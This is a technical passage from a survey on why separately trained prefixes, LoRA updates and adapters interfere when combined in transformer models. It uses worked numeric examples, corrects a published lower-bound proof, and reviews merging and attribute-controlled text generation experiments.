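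The same limit applies to rebalancing finished prefixes by adding a constant to the scores of their keys. Zweiger and colleagues add such constants to give a few keys the mass of many. In the example, adding constants could at best come close to $(1.5, 2.5)$, and even that would leave the text almost no weight.

Joint training can also change the values. With shares of 1/5 and 3/5, offsets of $D_1 = (10,0)$ and $D_2 = (0,5)$ give exactly $(2,3)$. These larger offsets compensate for dilution, so each prefix overshoots when used alone. The first would produce $(5,0)$, two and a half times the intended effect, and the second would produce $(0, 3.75)$.

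Training on a mixture of single and combined examples gives a compromise. If the attention masses stay fixed and the first prefix should have an effect of 2 both alone and in the pair, the offset with the smallest total squared error is about 4.83. That gives an effect of 2.41 alone, which is too large, and 0.97 in the pair, which is too small.

Patient records allow a better solution because only one cartridge matters for each question, so the others can be trained to receive low attention scores. This doesn't work for sentiment and cuisine, because both prefixes have to act on the same sentence and often on the same token. A prefix enters all 576 attention heads of BART-large, but a jointly trained pair could still learn to use different ones. The formula for one head doesn't rule out such a division, but it gives no reason to expect two separate training runs to produce it by chance.

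Another remedy is to take the prefix out of the softmax altogether. Wang and colleagues replace the prefix with a trained matrix $M$ and a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ of the query, and the head outputs

$$h_0 + \varphi(q)^\top M$$

The text keeps its full attention weight. Two such modules would add their terms, giving $(2,3)$ in the example. Wang and colleagues designed the method to improve a single module, and in tests with few training examples it beat ordinary prefixes by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six settings. That gain is only indirect evidence about dilution, because the trained matrix can also represent more functions than a prefix. Adding terms removes the competition for attention within a head, but the sum still passes through later nonlinear parts of the network, where the two shifts can interact.

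### A lower bound that does not hold

Huang and colleagues tried to prove the stronger claim that separately trained prefixes always differ from jointly trained ones by at least a certain amount. They concluded that combining separately trained prefixes leaves an "irreparable gap". Part of their argument is right, but the rest needs an assumption that often fails.

Let $h^*$ be the output of the head with jointly trained prefixes, and let $D_1$, $D_2$ and all the shares belong to the separately trained ones. Mutual interference in this head is the distance $\lVert h^* - h_{12} \rVert$. The proof begins with the triangle inequality:

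$$\lVert h^* - h_{12} \rVert \ge \lVert h^* - g h_0 \rVert - \lVert a D_1 + b D_2 \rVert$$

This step is correct. Next comes an assumption about the size of the joint shift:

$$\lVert h^* - h_0 \rVert > \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert + \lVert h_2 - h_0 \rVert$$

In words, two jointly trained prefixes move the output further than the two separate movements added together. Huang and colleagues justify this by saying that the prefixes interact. From there they arrive at the bound

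$$\lVert h^* - h_{12} \rVert > (t_1 - a)\lVert D_1 \rVert + (t_2 - b)\lVert D_2 \rVert$$

The right-hand side is positive, since dilution makes $a$ smaller than $t_1$ and $b$ smaller than $t_2$.

The running example contradicts the supposed minimum distance. If joint training produces $(2,3)$, that minimum is $0.3 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 4 = 1.8$, but the actual distance from $(0.8, 2.4)$ is 1.34. The error comes from the assumption, because the joint shift has length 3.61, while the separate shifts have lengths 2 and 3, which add up to 5.

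This doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. Even if joint training preserved both separate shifts in full, the length of their sum could not exceed the sum of their lengths, and would equal it only if both pointed in the same direction. The assumption therefore requires joint training to produce a larger shift than the full effects of both prefixes combined. Interaction could just as well make the joint shift smaller. For instance, both separate prefixes might push towards the style of a restaurant review, which the joint pair would need to do only once.

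The proof also has a gap even when the assumption is true. The assumption is an inequality between distances from $h_0$, but the next step applies it to distances from $g h_0$, which does not follow. For example, suppose the outputs are single numbers, the masses are still 1, 1 and 3, and $h_0 = D_1 = D_2 = 10$. The prefixes then leave the output unchanged, whether used alone or together, so $h_1 = h_2 = h_{12} = 10$. If joint training moves the output to 11, the assumption holds, because 1 is greater than 0. The true interference is 1, yet the formula gives a minimum of 4.5.

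A later step replaces $g h_0$ with $s_1 h_0$ and $s_2 h_0$, on the grounds that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are larger than $g$. This step can also fail when an offset points away from $h_0$. With $h_0 = 10$, $D_1 = -6$, $s_1 = 0.5$ and $g = 0.2$, the output $h_1$ is 2. Its distance is 0 from $g h_0$ and 3 from $s_1 h_0$, so the replacement raises the supposed lower bound instead of lowering it.

Both errors disappear if one measures the offsets from $h_0$ throughout. Because $g + a + b = 1$, the output of the separately trained pair satisfies

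$$h_{12} - h_0 = a(D_1 - h_0) + b(D_2 - h_0)$$

Two uses of the triangle inequality then give

$$\lVert h^* - h_{12} \rVert \ge \lVert h^* - h_0 \rVert - a\lVert D_1 - h_0 \rVert - b\lVert D_2 - h_0 \rVert$$

This holds without any assumption, although the right-hand side may be negative, in which case it says nothing useful. In the running example it gives 0.41, safely below the true 1.34. If one adds the assumption about the joint shift, and uses $\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert = t_1 \lVert D_1 - h_0 \rVert$, the result is

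$$\lVert h^* - h_{12} \rVert > (t_1 - a)\lVert D_1 - h_0 \rVert + (t_2 - b)\lVert D_2 - h_0 \rVert$$

Since $t_1 - a = b\,t_1$, the first term of the repaired bound is $b \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$, the part of the first prefix's shift that dilution removes. The second term is the corresponding part of the second prefix's shift. So if joint training does produce more than the two full shifts together, the separately trained pair must fall short of joint training by at least the amount dilution removes.

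Huang and colleagues infer from their version of the bound that shrinking a prefix's offset reduces it. The correct bound depends on the distance from $D_1$ to $h_0$, so shrinking the offset towards zero can increase the bound when $h_0$ is large. Reducing the prefix's attention share is safer because it weakens the shift in every case.

Without the assumption, the gap can be exactly zero. Suppose a text counts as negative when the first coordinate is at least 0.5 and as about Mexican food when the second is at least 2. Suppose also that the error on each task is zero once its threshold is met. The separately trained prefixes produce $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$, so each has zero error on its own task. Together they produce $(0.8, 2.4)$, which meets both thresholds despite the dilution. Joint training that starts from this pair has no error to reduce and leaves it unchanged, so $h^* = h_{12}$. The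 usual training loss for language models never becomes completely flat, so an exact zero is unlikely in practice. But the example disproves the claim that a gap always exists, and it shows that prefixes can be diluted without losing accuracy if they exceed their thresholds by enough.

Huang and colleagues also extend the bound from one head to a whole attention sublayer. For simplicity, they treat one factor of the output matrix $W_o$ as diagonal and replace its entries with their average. A real $W_o$ can shrink some directions almost to nothing, so differences in several heads may partly cancel. A rigorous extension would have to use the smallest factor by which $W_o$ can scale a vector, which could make the bound too small to matter for some models.

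### How the disturbance spreads through the layers

The analysis so far treats the query as fixed, which is correct in the first layer. The text's hidden states there are the same as in the frozen model, so the queries are like those used to train each prefix. The first layer's output contains the shifts from both prefixes, and the second layer computes its queries from that output. From the second layer on, the first prefix therefore receives queries that the second prefix has altered. Its offset $D_1$ is an average whose weights depend on the query, so the offset changes along with the share.

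We can extend the running example to a second layer by using the first layer's output directly as the query, without the residual connection or feed-forward sublayer. We assume the first prefix has one key in the second layer, $(1,0)$, keep the text's mass at 1, and ignore the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$. When the first prefix is alone, the query is $(2,0)$, so the prefix's score is 2 and its mass is $e^2$, or 7.4, which gives it 88% of the attention. With both prefixes in the first layer, the query is $(0.8, 2.4)$ and the first prefix's mass drops to 2.2. Its share would fall to 69% even if the second prefix had no keys in the second layer. If the second prefix has one key there, $(0,1)$, with a mass of 11.0, the first prefix's share falls to 16%.

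The text's own keys and values also change, because the model computes them from the altered hidden states. In deeper layers, $h_0$ is therefore what this head would produce if one removed the prefixes from this layer but kept them in the layers below, which differs from what the frozen model would produce for that text.

Experiments with a single prefix show that it does change attention in later layers. Within one layer, a prefix multiplies the attention weights of all the text's tokens by the same factor, $s_1$, so it can't change their weights relative to one another. Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains why prefixes are weak. Wang and colleagues agree for shallow networks, but they found that in deep language models prefixes change the attention pattern significantly, and longer prefixes change it more. Both can be right, because a prefix in one layer changes the queries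 and keys of the next.

Zweiger and colleagues saw the same effect when compressing stored text. Compressing the early layers changes the queries in later ones, so they worked through the layers in order and fitted each one to the queries produced by the layers already compressed, which gave a small but consistent improvement. Their compressed blocks are meant to preserve the outputs, so the later queries changed little. Combining two prefixes can move the queries much further from those each prefix was trained on, because prefixes are meant to change the outputs.

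Whether the disturbance grows depends on what the layers do with it. Suppose every layer adds a new error of size $\delta$ and multiplies the error it receives by a constant $c$. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total after $n$ layers is

$$\delta\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{n-1})$$

After twelve layers, the total error is $12\delta$ with $c = 1$ and about $40\delta$ with $c = 1.2$. With $c = 0.5$, it never exceeds $2\delta$, however many layers there are. The residual connection carries earlier errors forward, which tends to increase the total, but normalisation can reduce them and errors from different layers can cancel.

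A positive bound for each layer would therefore not prove that interference accumulates, because the bound compares two sets of prefixes that receive the same input. In a deep network, the separately and jointly trained models feed different inputs into every layer after the first. Huang and colleagues write only that the bound "might accumulate". The algebra supports this cautious wording, because a prefix inserted in every layer can be diluted again in each one, and from the second layer on it also has to work with queries that did not occur in its training.

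## How added adapters and LoRA updates disturb each other

The outputs of two LoRA updates to the same weight matrix add together, and each keeps its full strength, unlike two prefixes, which share a fixed total of attention weight in a softmax. The updates still interfere, because each also acts on inputs from the other's task, and because later steps in the transformer are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two changes is not the sum of their separate effects.

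### Inputs from the other task

Let $x_1$ be an input that reaches a weight matrix while the model works on the first task. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, write the output of the plain sum as

$$(W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)\,x_1 = (W_0 + B_1A_1)\,x_1 + B_2A_2\,x_1$$

The first term on the right is the layer's output with the first module alone. The second term is an extra shift that the second module's training did not limit, because $x_1$ was not in its training data. The user wants part of this shift if both modules should act on the same text, as with negative sentiment and Mexican food, but all of it is a disturbance if the modules are for different tasks.

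Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and every input from the second task is $(0,1)$. A rank-1 module with $A_2 = (0.6, 1)$ and $B_2 = 2$ outputs 2 for that input, but it also outputs 1.2 for a first-task input of $(1,0)$. The 0.6 remains from LoRA's random initialization of $A$. Plain gradient descent never changes it, because the gradient for each row of $A$ is a combination of the training inputs, and their first coordinate is always zero. Training all of $W_0$ on the same data would leave the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged, because the first coordinate of that update starts at zero and stays there.

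Real inputs overlap much more than these. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with a few hundred million weights, Zhang and Zhou found that the inputs from one task typically span every available direction, so no useful $A_2$ can map them all to zero. They started $A_2$ in the directions in which the other tasks' inputs vary least. On eight GLUE tasks, ordinary LoRA modules averaged 88.05 when used alone and 70.04 after merging with a scaled sum. Modules with the new starting point averaged 87.87 alone and 76.59 merged, cutting the drop by more than a third. Training then moved $A$ by at most about 14%, so its starting values largely determine how a module affects other tasks' inputs. On T5-large, however, the merged score rose only from 52.96 to 55.79, while the modules scored about 87 alone.

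### Products of two updates

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so updates to the two matrices multiply each other. Suppose module $i$ adds $U_i$ to the query matrix and $V_i$ to the key matrix. The score between tokens with hidden states $x$ and $z$ is then

$$\big((W_q + U_1 + U_2)\,x\big) \cdot \big((W_k + V_1 + V_2)\,z\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives the terms $U_1x \cdot V_2z$ and $U_2x \cdot V_1z$, which occur in neither single-module model.

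Suppose the hidden states and the query and key weights are single numbers equal to 1, and each of two modules adds 0.5 to both weights. One module alone raises the score from 1 to $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, a change of 1.25. Together the modules raise it to $2 \times 2 = 4$, a change of 3, which is 0.5 more than the sum of their separate changes. The extra 0.5 comes from the two cross terms, and it multiplies the token's exponentiated score by a further 1.65 (ignoring the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$). Cross terms shrink faster than the updates do. If each module added only 0.05, they would make up about 2% of the combined change instead of 17%.

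Leaving the key matrix unchanged avoids these terms, but the modules can still interact when attention weights are multiplied by values. Suppose one module raises a token's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.8 and the other raises its value from 1 to 3. Together they raise the token's contribution to the output from 0.5 to 2.4, whereas adding their separate effects of 0.3 and 1 to the original 0.5 would give 1.8.

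The cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ appear only when the factors $B$ and $A$ are averaged separately. They can seriously distort the merged update even when the modules agree. For example, changing the sign of both $B$ and $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so one module could be $(B, A)$ and the other $(-B, -A)$. The two updates are identical, but averaging the factors gives zero.

*Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) describes a related problem with the order of units inside a module. A LoRA module of rank $r$ consists of $r$ units, each made of one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$, and reordering the units does not change the product $BA$. If two copies of a rank-2 module list their units in opposite order, averaging the factors gives half of the correct update plus half of a wrong one, in which each column is paired with the other unit's row. Summing or averaging the products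 $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ avoids both problems. Aligning the units before averaging the factors helps only if the two modules have corresponding units. In an experiment with two modules that differed in a single task-specific unit, merging that unit still lowered performance.

### Nonlinear functions between the layers

Huang and colleagues attribute interference between prefixes to the attention sublayers, where the trained vectors interact. They suggest that adding vectors to the hidden states position by position, outside the attention sublayer, avoids direct interaction. The addition does avoid it, but the sum then enters a feed-forward sublayer, which also works position by position and contains a nonlinear function.

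A unit that uses the ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, outputs 0 when its input is −1. If one module adds 0.8 to the input, the input rises to −0.2 and the output stays at 0. A second module that adds the same amount also leaves the output at 0 on its own. Together, the two modules raise the input to 0.6, and the output becomes 0.6. Testing each module separately would therefore suggest that neither affects this unit.

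The nonlinearity can also make the combined effect too small. If the input is 1 and each module adds −0.8, either one alone lowers the output by 0.8, but the pair lowers it by only 1 instead of 1.6. So position-wise layers cause interference even without a softmax. Huang and colleagues' own modules also affect the softmax, because they include trained positions in the input. Later attention layers compute keys and values from those positions, so two such modules again share a denominator.

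Normalisation causes dilution similar to that seen with prefixes. A simplified version divides a hidden state by its length. If the hidden state is $(1,0)$ and the first module adds $(0,1)$, the normalised result is $(0.71, 0.71)$. If a second module also adds $(3,0)$, the sum is $(4,1)$ and the normalised result is $(0.97, 0.24)$. The first module's offset is unchanged, but its effect on the next sublayer has fallen by two thirds.

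Parallel adapters also add exactly, whatever nonlinear functions they contain, and interact only further on. Placing the same two adapters in sequence instead changes the result by

$$g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the additions that the two adapters compute. This is small if the second adapter is insensitive to the first one's offset, which separate training does nothing to ensure.

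### Changed inputs in later layers

Even a network without nonlinear functions would have cross terms, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. If twelve layers each multiply a number by 1, a module that raises every factor to 1.05 raises the final output from 1 to 1.80. Two such modules together raise each factor to 1.10 and the output to 3.14. This is an increase of 2.14, while the separate increases add up to 1.59.

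*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in RegMean, an existing merging method. For each layer, RegMean finds the single weight matrix whose outputs are as close as possible to those of the original models, each on inputs from its own task. This least-squares problem has an exact formula for its solution. But RegMean collects the inputs from the separate models, and once the earlier layers have been merged, the later ones receive different inputs.

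Buzzega and colleagues compared the means and covariances of the inputs before and after merging. On eight image classification tasks, the distance between the two sets of statistics rose sharply with depth. It was greater in the larger of their two image models, and greater at the query, key and value matrices than at the output matrix. This distance depends on the scale of the hidden states, as does the one Huang and colleagues computed, so the rise alone does not establish that the harm accumulates.

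The correction in Chain of Merges gives better evidence. It merges the first layer, runs the examples through it, uses the resulting hidden states to merge the second layer, and continues upward. The table compares merging with the original inputs to merging with the recomputed ones, using average accuracy as a percentage of what the individual LoRA modules achieved.

| Model | Original inputs | Recomputed inputs |
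|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 74.3 | 85.8 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 83.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3-8B (language) | 97.5 | 99.8 |

Because nothing else changed, outdated inputs must account for a large part of the loss on the smaller image model. They matter much less for the language tasks, where there was little loss to recover. The method needs some examples from every task (about 100 per task worked nearly as well as 500), so someone who has only the finished modules can't use it. Some error also remains after the correction, because one matrix generally can't reproduce the outputs of several.

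LoRA modules were harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models in these experiments. On ViT-B/32, a scaled sum kept 63.9% of individual accuracy with LoRA and 76.7% with full fine-tuning. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the updates for different tasks in the same few directions, where errors from early layers then grow. The random starting values left in $A$ could also contribute, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

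### Curvature and excess loss

The mechanisms above concern what a network computes. Moayedikia instead bounds the excess loss, which depends on how far merging moves the weights and how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Merging moves them away from the solution $\theta_k$ for task $k$ by

$$d_k = (\lambda_k - 1)\,\tau_k + \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda_j \tau_j$$

Let $H_k$ be the Hessian of the task's loss at $\theta_k$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature in every direction. Moayedikia's *interference functional* is the squared length of the displacement, weighted by this curvature:

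$$\Omega_k = d_k^\top H_k\, d_k$$

A short step along a steep direction can add much more to $\Omega_k$ than a long step along a flat one. Expanding the product gives one term from the other tasks' updates, one from shrinking the task's own update, and one that depends on how the other tasks' updates align with the task's own.

The bound on the excess loss is

$$L_k(\theta(\lambda)) - L_k(\theta_k) \le \tfrac12\,\Omega_k + \epsilon_g \lVert d_k \rVert + \tfrac{\rho}{6}\,\lVert d_k \rVert^3$$

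where $\epsilon_g$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient at $\theta_k$ and $\rho$ limits how quickly the curvature changes. It follows from approximating the loss by a quadratic around $\theta_k$. The term with $\epsilon_g$ allows for training that stopped short of a minimum, and the cubic term for the error of the approximation.

If the loss is quadratic and $\theta_k$ is its minimum, both extra terms vanish and the excess loss is exactly $\tfrac12\Omega_k$. The modules are then ε-composable if and only if the largest $\Omega_k$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. If the loss is not quadratic, merging may do no harm even when $\Omega_k$ is large, because higher-order terms can cancel it.

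For the plain sum of two modules, $d_1 = \tau_2$ and so $\Omega_1 = \tau_2^\top H_1 \tau_2$. The harm to the first task depends on the second update and the first task's curvature, not on the angle between the two updates. This goes against the common merging advice to keep updates at right angles.

Moayedikia gives an example with two weights in which updates at right angles interfere more than updates that overlap completely. Both losses have curvature 0.1 along the first weight and 10 along the second. If the updates are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their sum raises the first task's loss by 5. If both are $(1,0)$, their sum raises each loss by only 0.05. Parallel adapters with separate parameters can also interfere, even though their updates are at right angles because they share no parameters.

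Moayedikia tested how accurate the approximation is on logistic regression, whose loss is not quadratic. The test used the same 15-parameter classifier as before, but without a penalty. Moayedikia trained it to the exact minimum on each of two tasks, then added the other task's update multiplied by a factor $s$. Twenty random problems gave 40 cases. The middle columns of the table show the error when $\tfrac12\Omega_k$ is used to predict the true excess loss.

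| Factor $s$ | Median error | 90th percentile of error | Full bound divided by true excess loss, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 22% | 62% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 69% | 2.5 |

The full bound held in every case. The curvature term alone typically stayed within 10% of the true value only up to about $s = 0.36$, well short of the plain sum, and it was more often too low than too high. So even for a very small classifier, the exact quadratic result is accurate only when the added update is small. For BERT, a rough estimate of the curvature predicted the damage no better than the plain length of $d_k$.

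The direction of the updates matters again when training stops before the minimum. Suppose two modules have the same loss, $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, and each stops at $x = 0.5$ with a loss of 0.125. Their sum is 1, where the loss is zero. Adding the updates lowers the loss because they point the same way, which is one way merging can produce a negative excess loss.

Moayedikia found that this first-order effect can dominate. In the experiment that penalised movement away from the starting weights, the trained models were no longer at the minimum of their task's loss. With a weak penalty of 0.14, the first-order part of the excess loss was 0.025 and the curvature part was 0.180. With a penalty of 7.9, the first-order part was 22 times as large as the curvature part. Keeping $\Omega_k$ small during training therefore does not guarantee a good merge, because much of the remaining loss may come from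 the first-order term, which $\Omega_k$ leaves out.

### A shared solution that separate training misses

Interference doesn't require the tasks to conflict. Take two weights $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, and the losses

$$L_1 = \tfrac12(x + y - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12(x - 1)^2$$

The point $(1,0)$ makes both losses zero. Trained alone on $L_1$, gradient descent changes $x$ and $y$ equally and stops at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. On $L_2$ it changes only $x$ and stops at $(1,0)$. Each module solves its own task perfectly, but the plain sum is $(1.5, 0.5)$:

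| Weights | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First module, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Second module, $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum, $(1.5, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Average, $(0.75, 0.25)$ | 0 | 0.031 |
| Joint training, $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

The curvature formula gives the same numbers. For the first task, $\Omega_1 = 1$ and half of it is 0.5. For the second, $\Omega_2 = 0.25$ and half of it is 0.125.

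Both modules increase $x$, and their sum overshoots because each was trained without the other's increase. Averaging does much better here, though it does not reach zero on the second task. The only merging coefficients that reach zero on both tasks are 0 for the first module and 1 for the second, which discards the first module.

A different pair of single-task solutions would have added up correctly. $L_1$ is zero anywhere on the line $x + y = 1$, and $L_2$ is zero wherever $x = 1$. The updates $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ therefore each solve their own task, and their sum, $(1,0)$, solves both. But the separate losses don't favour this pair. In the second run, for example, $L_2$ doesn't depend on $y$, so training doesn't push $y$ towards −1.

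Joint training on the combined loss reaches $(1,0)$, but the resulting modules may not work alone. If both modules start at zero and only their sum enters the loss, they receive the same gradient and each ends at $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which gives each a loss of 0.125 on its own task. Adding the single-module losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ to the training objective fixes this, because the only solution with zero total loss is then the pair $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In this example, the same two modules can work perfectly both alone and together because linear updates don't have the dilution that can force prefixes to compromise between the two.

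### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a name to the condition under which adding task vectors works. Let $D_t$ be the set of possible inputs for task $t$, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A model $f$ has *weight disentanglement* for these task vectors if

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of them} \end{cases}$$

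Each task vector may change the model's outputs by any amount on inputs from its own task, but it must not change them on any other inputs. This condition is stricter than ε-composability, which constrains only the loss, though a module that learned nothing satisfies both.

The definition suits a model that classifies cars in one request and satellite photographs in the next, but not one that produces negative reviews of Mexican restaurants, because there both modules must change the output for the same text. A theory that assumes separate inputs can't be used to predict when the modules' effects will combine properly on shared ones.

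Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. For pairs of tasks, they measured how often adding one task's vector changed predictions on the other task's inputs. These changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became more common once the coefficients exceeded 1. Pretraining was essential. When they fine-tuned a randomly initialised ViT-B/32 separately on each of eight tasks, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged model got 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one.

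They also replaced the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights:

$$f_{lin}(x;\, \theta_0 + \tau) = f(x;\, \theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In this model, the effects of two updates on the outputs add exactly, so all the cross terms from attention, nonlinear functions and depth disappear. The extra shift on the other task's inputs remains, now in the form $J(x_1)\,\tau_2$. Training and merging the linearised ViT-B/32 on eight tasks gave 76.5% accuracy, against 71.4% for the ordinary network, and kept 85.4% of single-task accuracy instead of 76.5%. For ViT-L/14 the share rose from 88.8% to 93.5%.

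Linearisation therefore helps, but the smaller model still lost almost 15% of its single-task accuracy even without cross terms. Interference can occur in a perfectly linear model because the second task's update, $\tau_2$, changes the output on the first task's input, $x_1$, whenever $J(x_1)\,\tau_2$ is not zero. *Model Merging* (2026) is therefore incomplete in attributing interference to nonlinear fine-tuning that distorts directions in weight space.

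Low disentanglement error can also mean that the updates hardly do anything. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) reports low error near the starting weights in image models pretrained by several methods, including some without captions. But the best merging coefficients were between 0 and 0.15, and exactly zero for one pretraining method. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled images, the merged model scored 81.7%, compared with 80.7% for training only a final classification layer for each task on the frozen pretrained network and 91.7% for full single-task training. Nearly all of the merged model's accuracy therefore came from the pretrained features and the separate classification layers.

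Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement describes the desired result without explaining its cause. They propose that it arises when different tasks rely on different internal features, which they identify with the columns of the weight matrices. They prove that this is sufficient under the linear approximation, because $J(x_1)\,\tau_2$ is zero when the second task changes only its own features. They acknowledge that real tasks usually share features, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold.

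As evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the columns of a pretrained CLIP model's weight matrices are nearly at right angles to one another. This is weak support, because random vectors with several hundred coordinates are also within a few degrees of a right angle. Their proof instead requires $\tau_2$ to be at right angles to the first task's gradients. In the two-loss example, the updates $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are 135 degrees apart but combine perfectly, because each is at right angles to the gradient of the other task's output. The first task's output, $x + y$, has gradient $(1,1)$, and the second task's output, $x$, has gradient $(1,0)$.

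Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, connect this condition to the curvature account. In a linearised model, adding $\tau_2$ with coefficient 1 changes the outputs on the first task's inputs by an average squared amount of

$$\tau_2^\top G_1\, \tau_2, \qquad G_1 = \text{average of } J(x)^\top J(x) \text{ over the first task's inputs}$$

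When the loss is half the squared error, $G_1$ is also the loss's Hessian, so this expression equals Moayedikia's $\Omega_1$ for the plain sum. Disentanglement on the first task's inputs then means $\Omega_1$ is zero.

This form also offers a way to reduce interference without pooling the data. Whoever trains the first module can pass a summary of $G_1$ to whoever trains the second, who can then penalise $\tau_2^\top G_1 \tau_2$ without seeing the first task's examples. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it with two small matrices per layer, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing how sensitive the model's output is to the layer's output. Zhang and Zhou's starting point for $A_2$ uses only information about the layer's inputs.

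Adjusting the merging coefficients after training can't replace such changes to the modules. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) chooses the coefficients that bring the merged model's output probabilities as close as possible to each specialist's on its own task. The paper proves that the difference can reach zero only if some choice of coefficients gives weight disentanglement. If none does, the best coefficients can only divide the remaining difference among the tasks.

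## Experiments on controlling several features of a text at once

Experiments are needed to measure how much modules disturb each other, because the formulas for attention and weights show only how they can. The first controlled measurements, from 2022 and 2023, used small models such as GPT-2 medium (345 million weights). They mostly covered one task, writing a text with several requested features, each handled by its own module. Later tests used larger models. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), for instance, combines individually trained LoRA-type modules for sentiment and topic in Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

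### The first reports of lost control

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, trained sentiment prefixes on Amazon reviews and topic prefixes on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics. They inserted one prefix of each kind into GPT-2 medium and concluded that the pair could "effectively control" both features. This conclusion is fair compared with GPT-2 medium alone, which produced the requested topic 7.2% of the time. But a topic prefix produced it 90.3% of the time by itself, and only 64.9% with the negative sentiment prefix and 71.2% with the positive one.

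To fix this, they trained the prefixes jointly, which requires no texts with two labels. When a review has only a sentiment label, a second network predicts its topic, and the model learns to reproduce the review using both prefixes. Starting from the already trained prefixes, joint training raised sentiment accuracy from 66.0% to 81.2% for negative texts and from 81.8% to 88.9% for positive ones. Topic accuracy rose to 76.9% and 73.1%, still well below 90.3%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, more than doubled, from about 17 to about 40, so the texts were probably less fluent.

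Some of the gain may come from the extra training steps. The training objective also mattered. Qian and colleagues included a term that trains each prefix to make texts with other labels less likely, so the negative prefix, for example, learns to avoid positive reviews. Without this term, the jointly trained topic prefixes scored 38.1% and 45.3%, worse than the separately trained prefixes trained with it.

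*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) attributed such losses to "mutual interference", which Huang and colleagues later defined a way to measure. Gu and colleagues reran both of Qian and colleagues' methods with three features: sentiment, news topic and the absence of toxic language. Concatenated prefixes averaged 77.2% and the jointly trained version 81.3%. Joint training still left large losses on some features. A prefix for business news scored 93.5% alone, but business texts from the jointly trained version averaged 60.5%, and 41.7% when positive sentiment was also requested. Gu and colleagues say this is because positive business news is rare in the data.

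Their own method combines the features before anything enters the language model. An encoder turns each training sentence into a point in a shared space, and a small network turns that point into a prefix from which the frozen model can reconstruct the sentence. One added loss term keeps the features distinguishable, and another pulls the centres of the different datasets together. To combine features, a search repeatedly finds the *K* nearest sentences with each requested feature and moves to their average. The small network then turns the final point into a single prefix. With *K* = 200, accuracy averaged 87.4%.

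With *K* = 5,000, the search averages all the sentences that have a feature and ends midway between the centres of the features, where few sentences may have both. Accuracy then fell to 75.5%, about as low as with concatenated prefixes, even though the model had only one prefix and no other prefix competed with it for attention. A poor choice of target can therefore reduce accuracy about as much as concatenation does, but this doesn't establish that concatenated prefixes fail for the same reason.

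### Separately trained modules on restaurant reviews

The Yelp experiment by Huang and colleagues, the source of the running example, is a broader comparison. They used 30,000 training sentences for each value of a feature and tested combinations of two to four separately trained modules. For each combination, the model continued 15 neutral openings, such as "The lake" or "Once upon a time", 25 times each.

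When two prefixes were combined, average sentiment accuracy fell from 84.8% to 47.5%, about chance, and perplexity rose from 22 to 147. The table shows scores before and after combination, including those for Prompt Gating, which Huang and colleagues designed to reduce interference.

| Method | Positive sentiment (%) | Negative sentiment (%) | Cuisine (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 70.7 → 61.0 | 98.9 → 34.1 | 78.5 → 69.1 | 22 → 147 |
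| Input-only prompts | 52.0 → 54.1 | 56.3 → 42.4 | 56.9 → 48.1 | 48 → 41 |
| Gu and colleagues' shared space | 91.3 → 56.3 | 98.0 → 98.7 | 81.9 → 67.0 | 33 → 53 |
| Prompt Gating | 91.7 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 94.3 | 83.0 → 75.0 | 22 → 22 |

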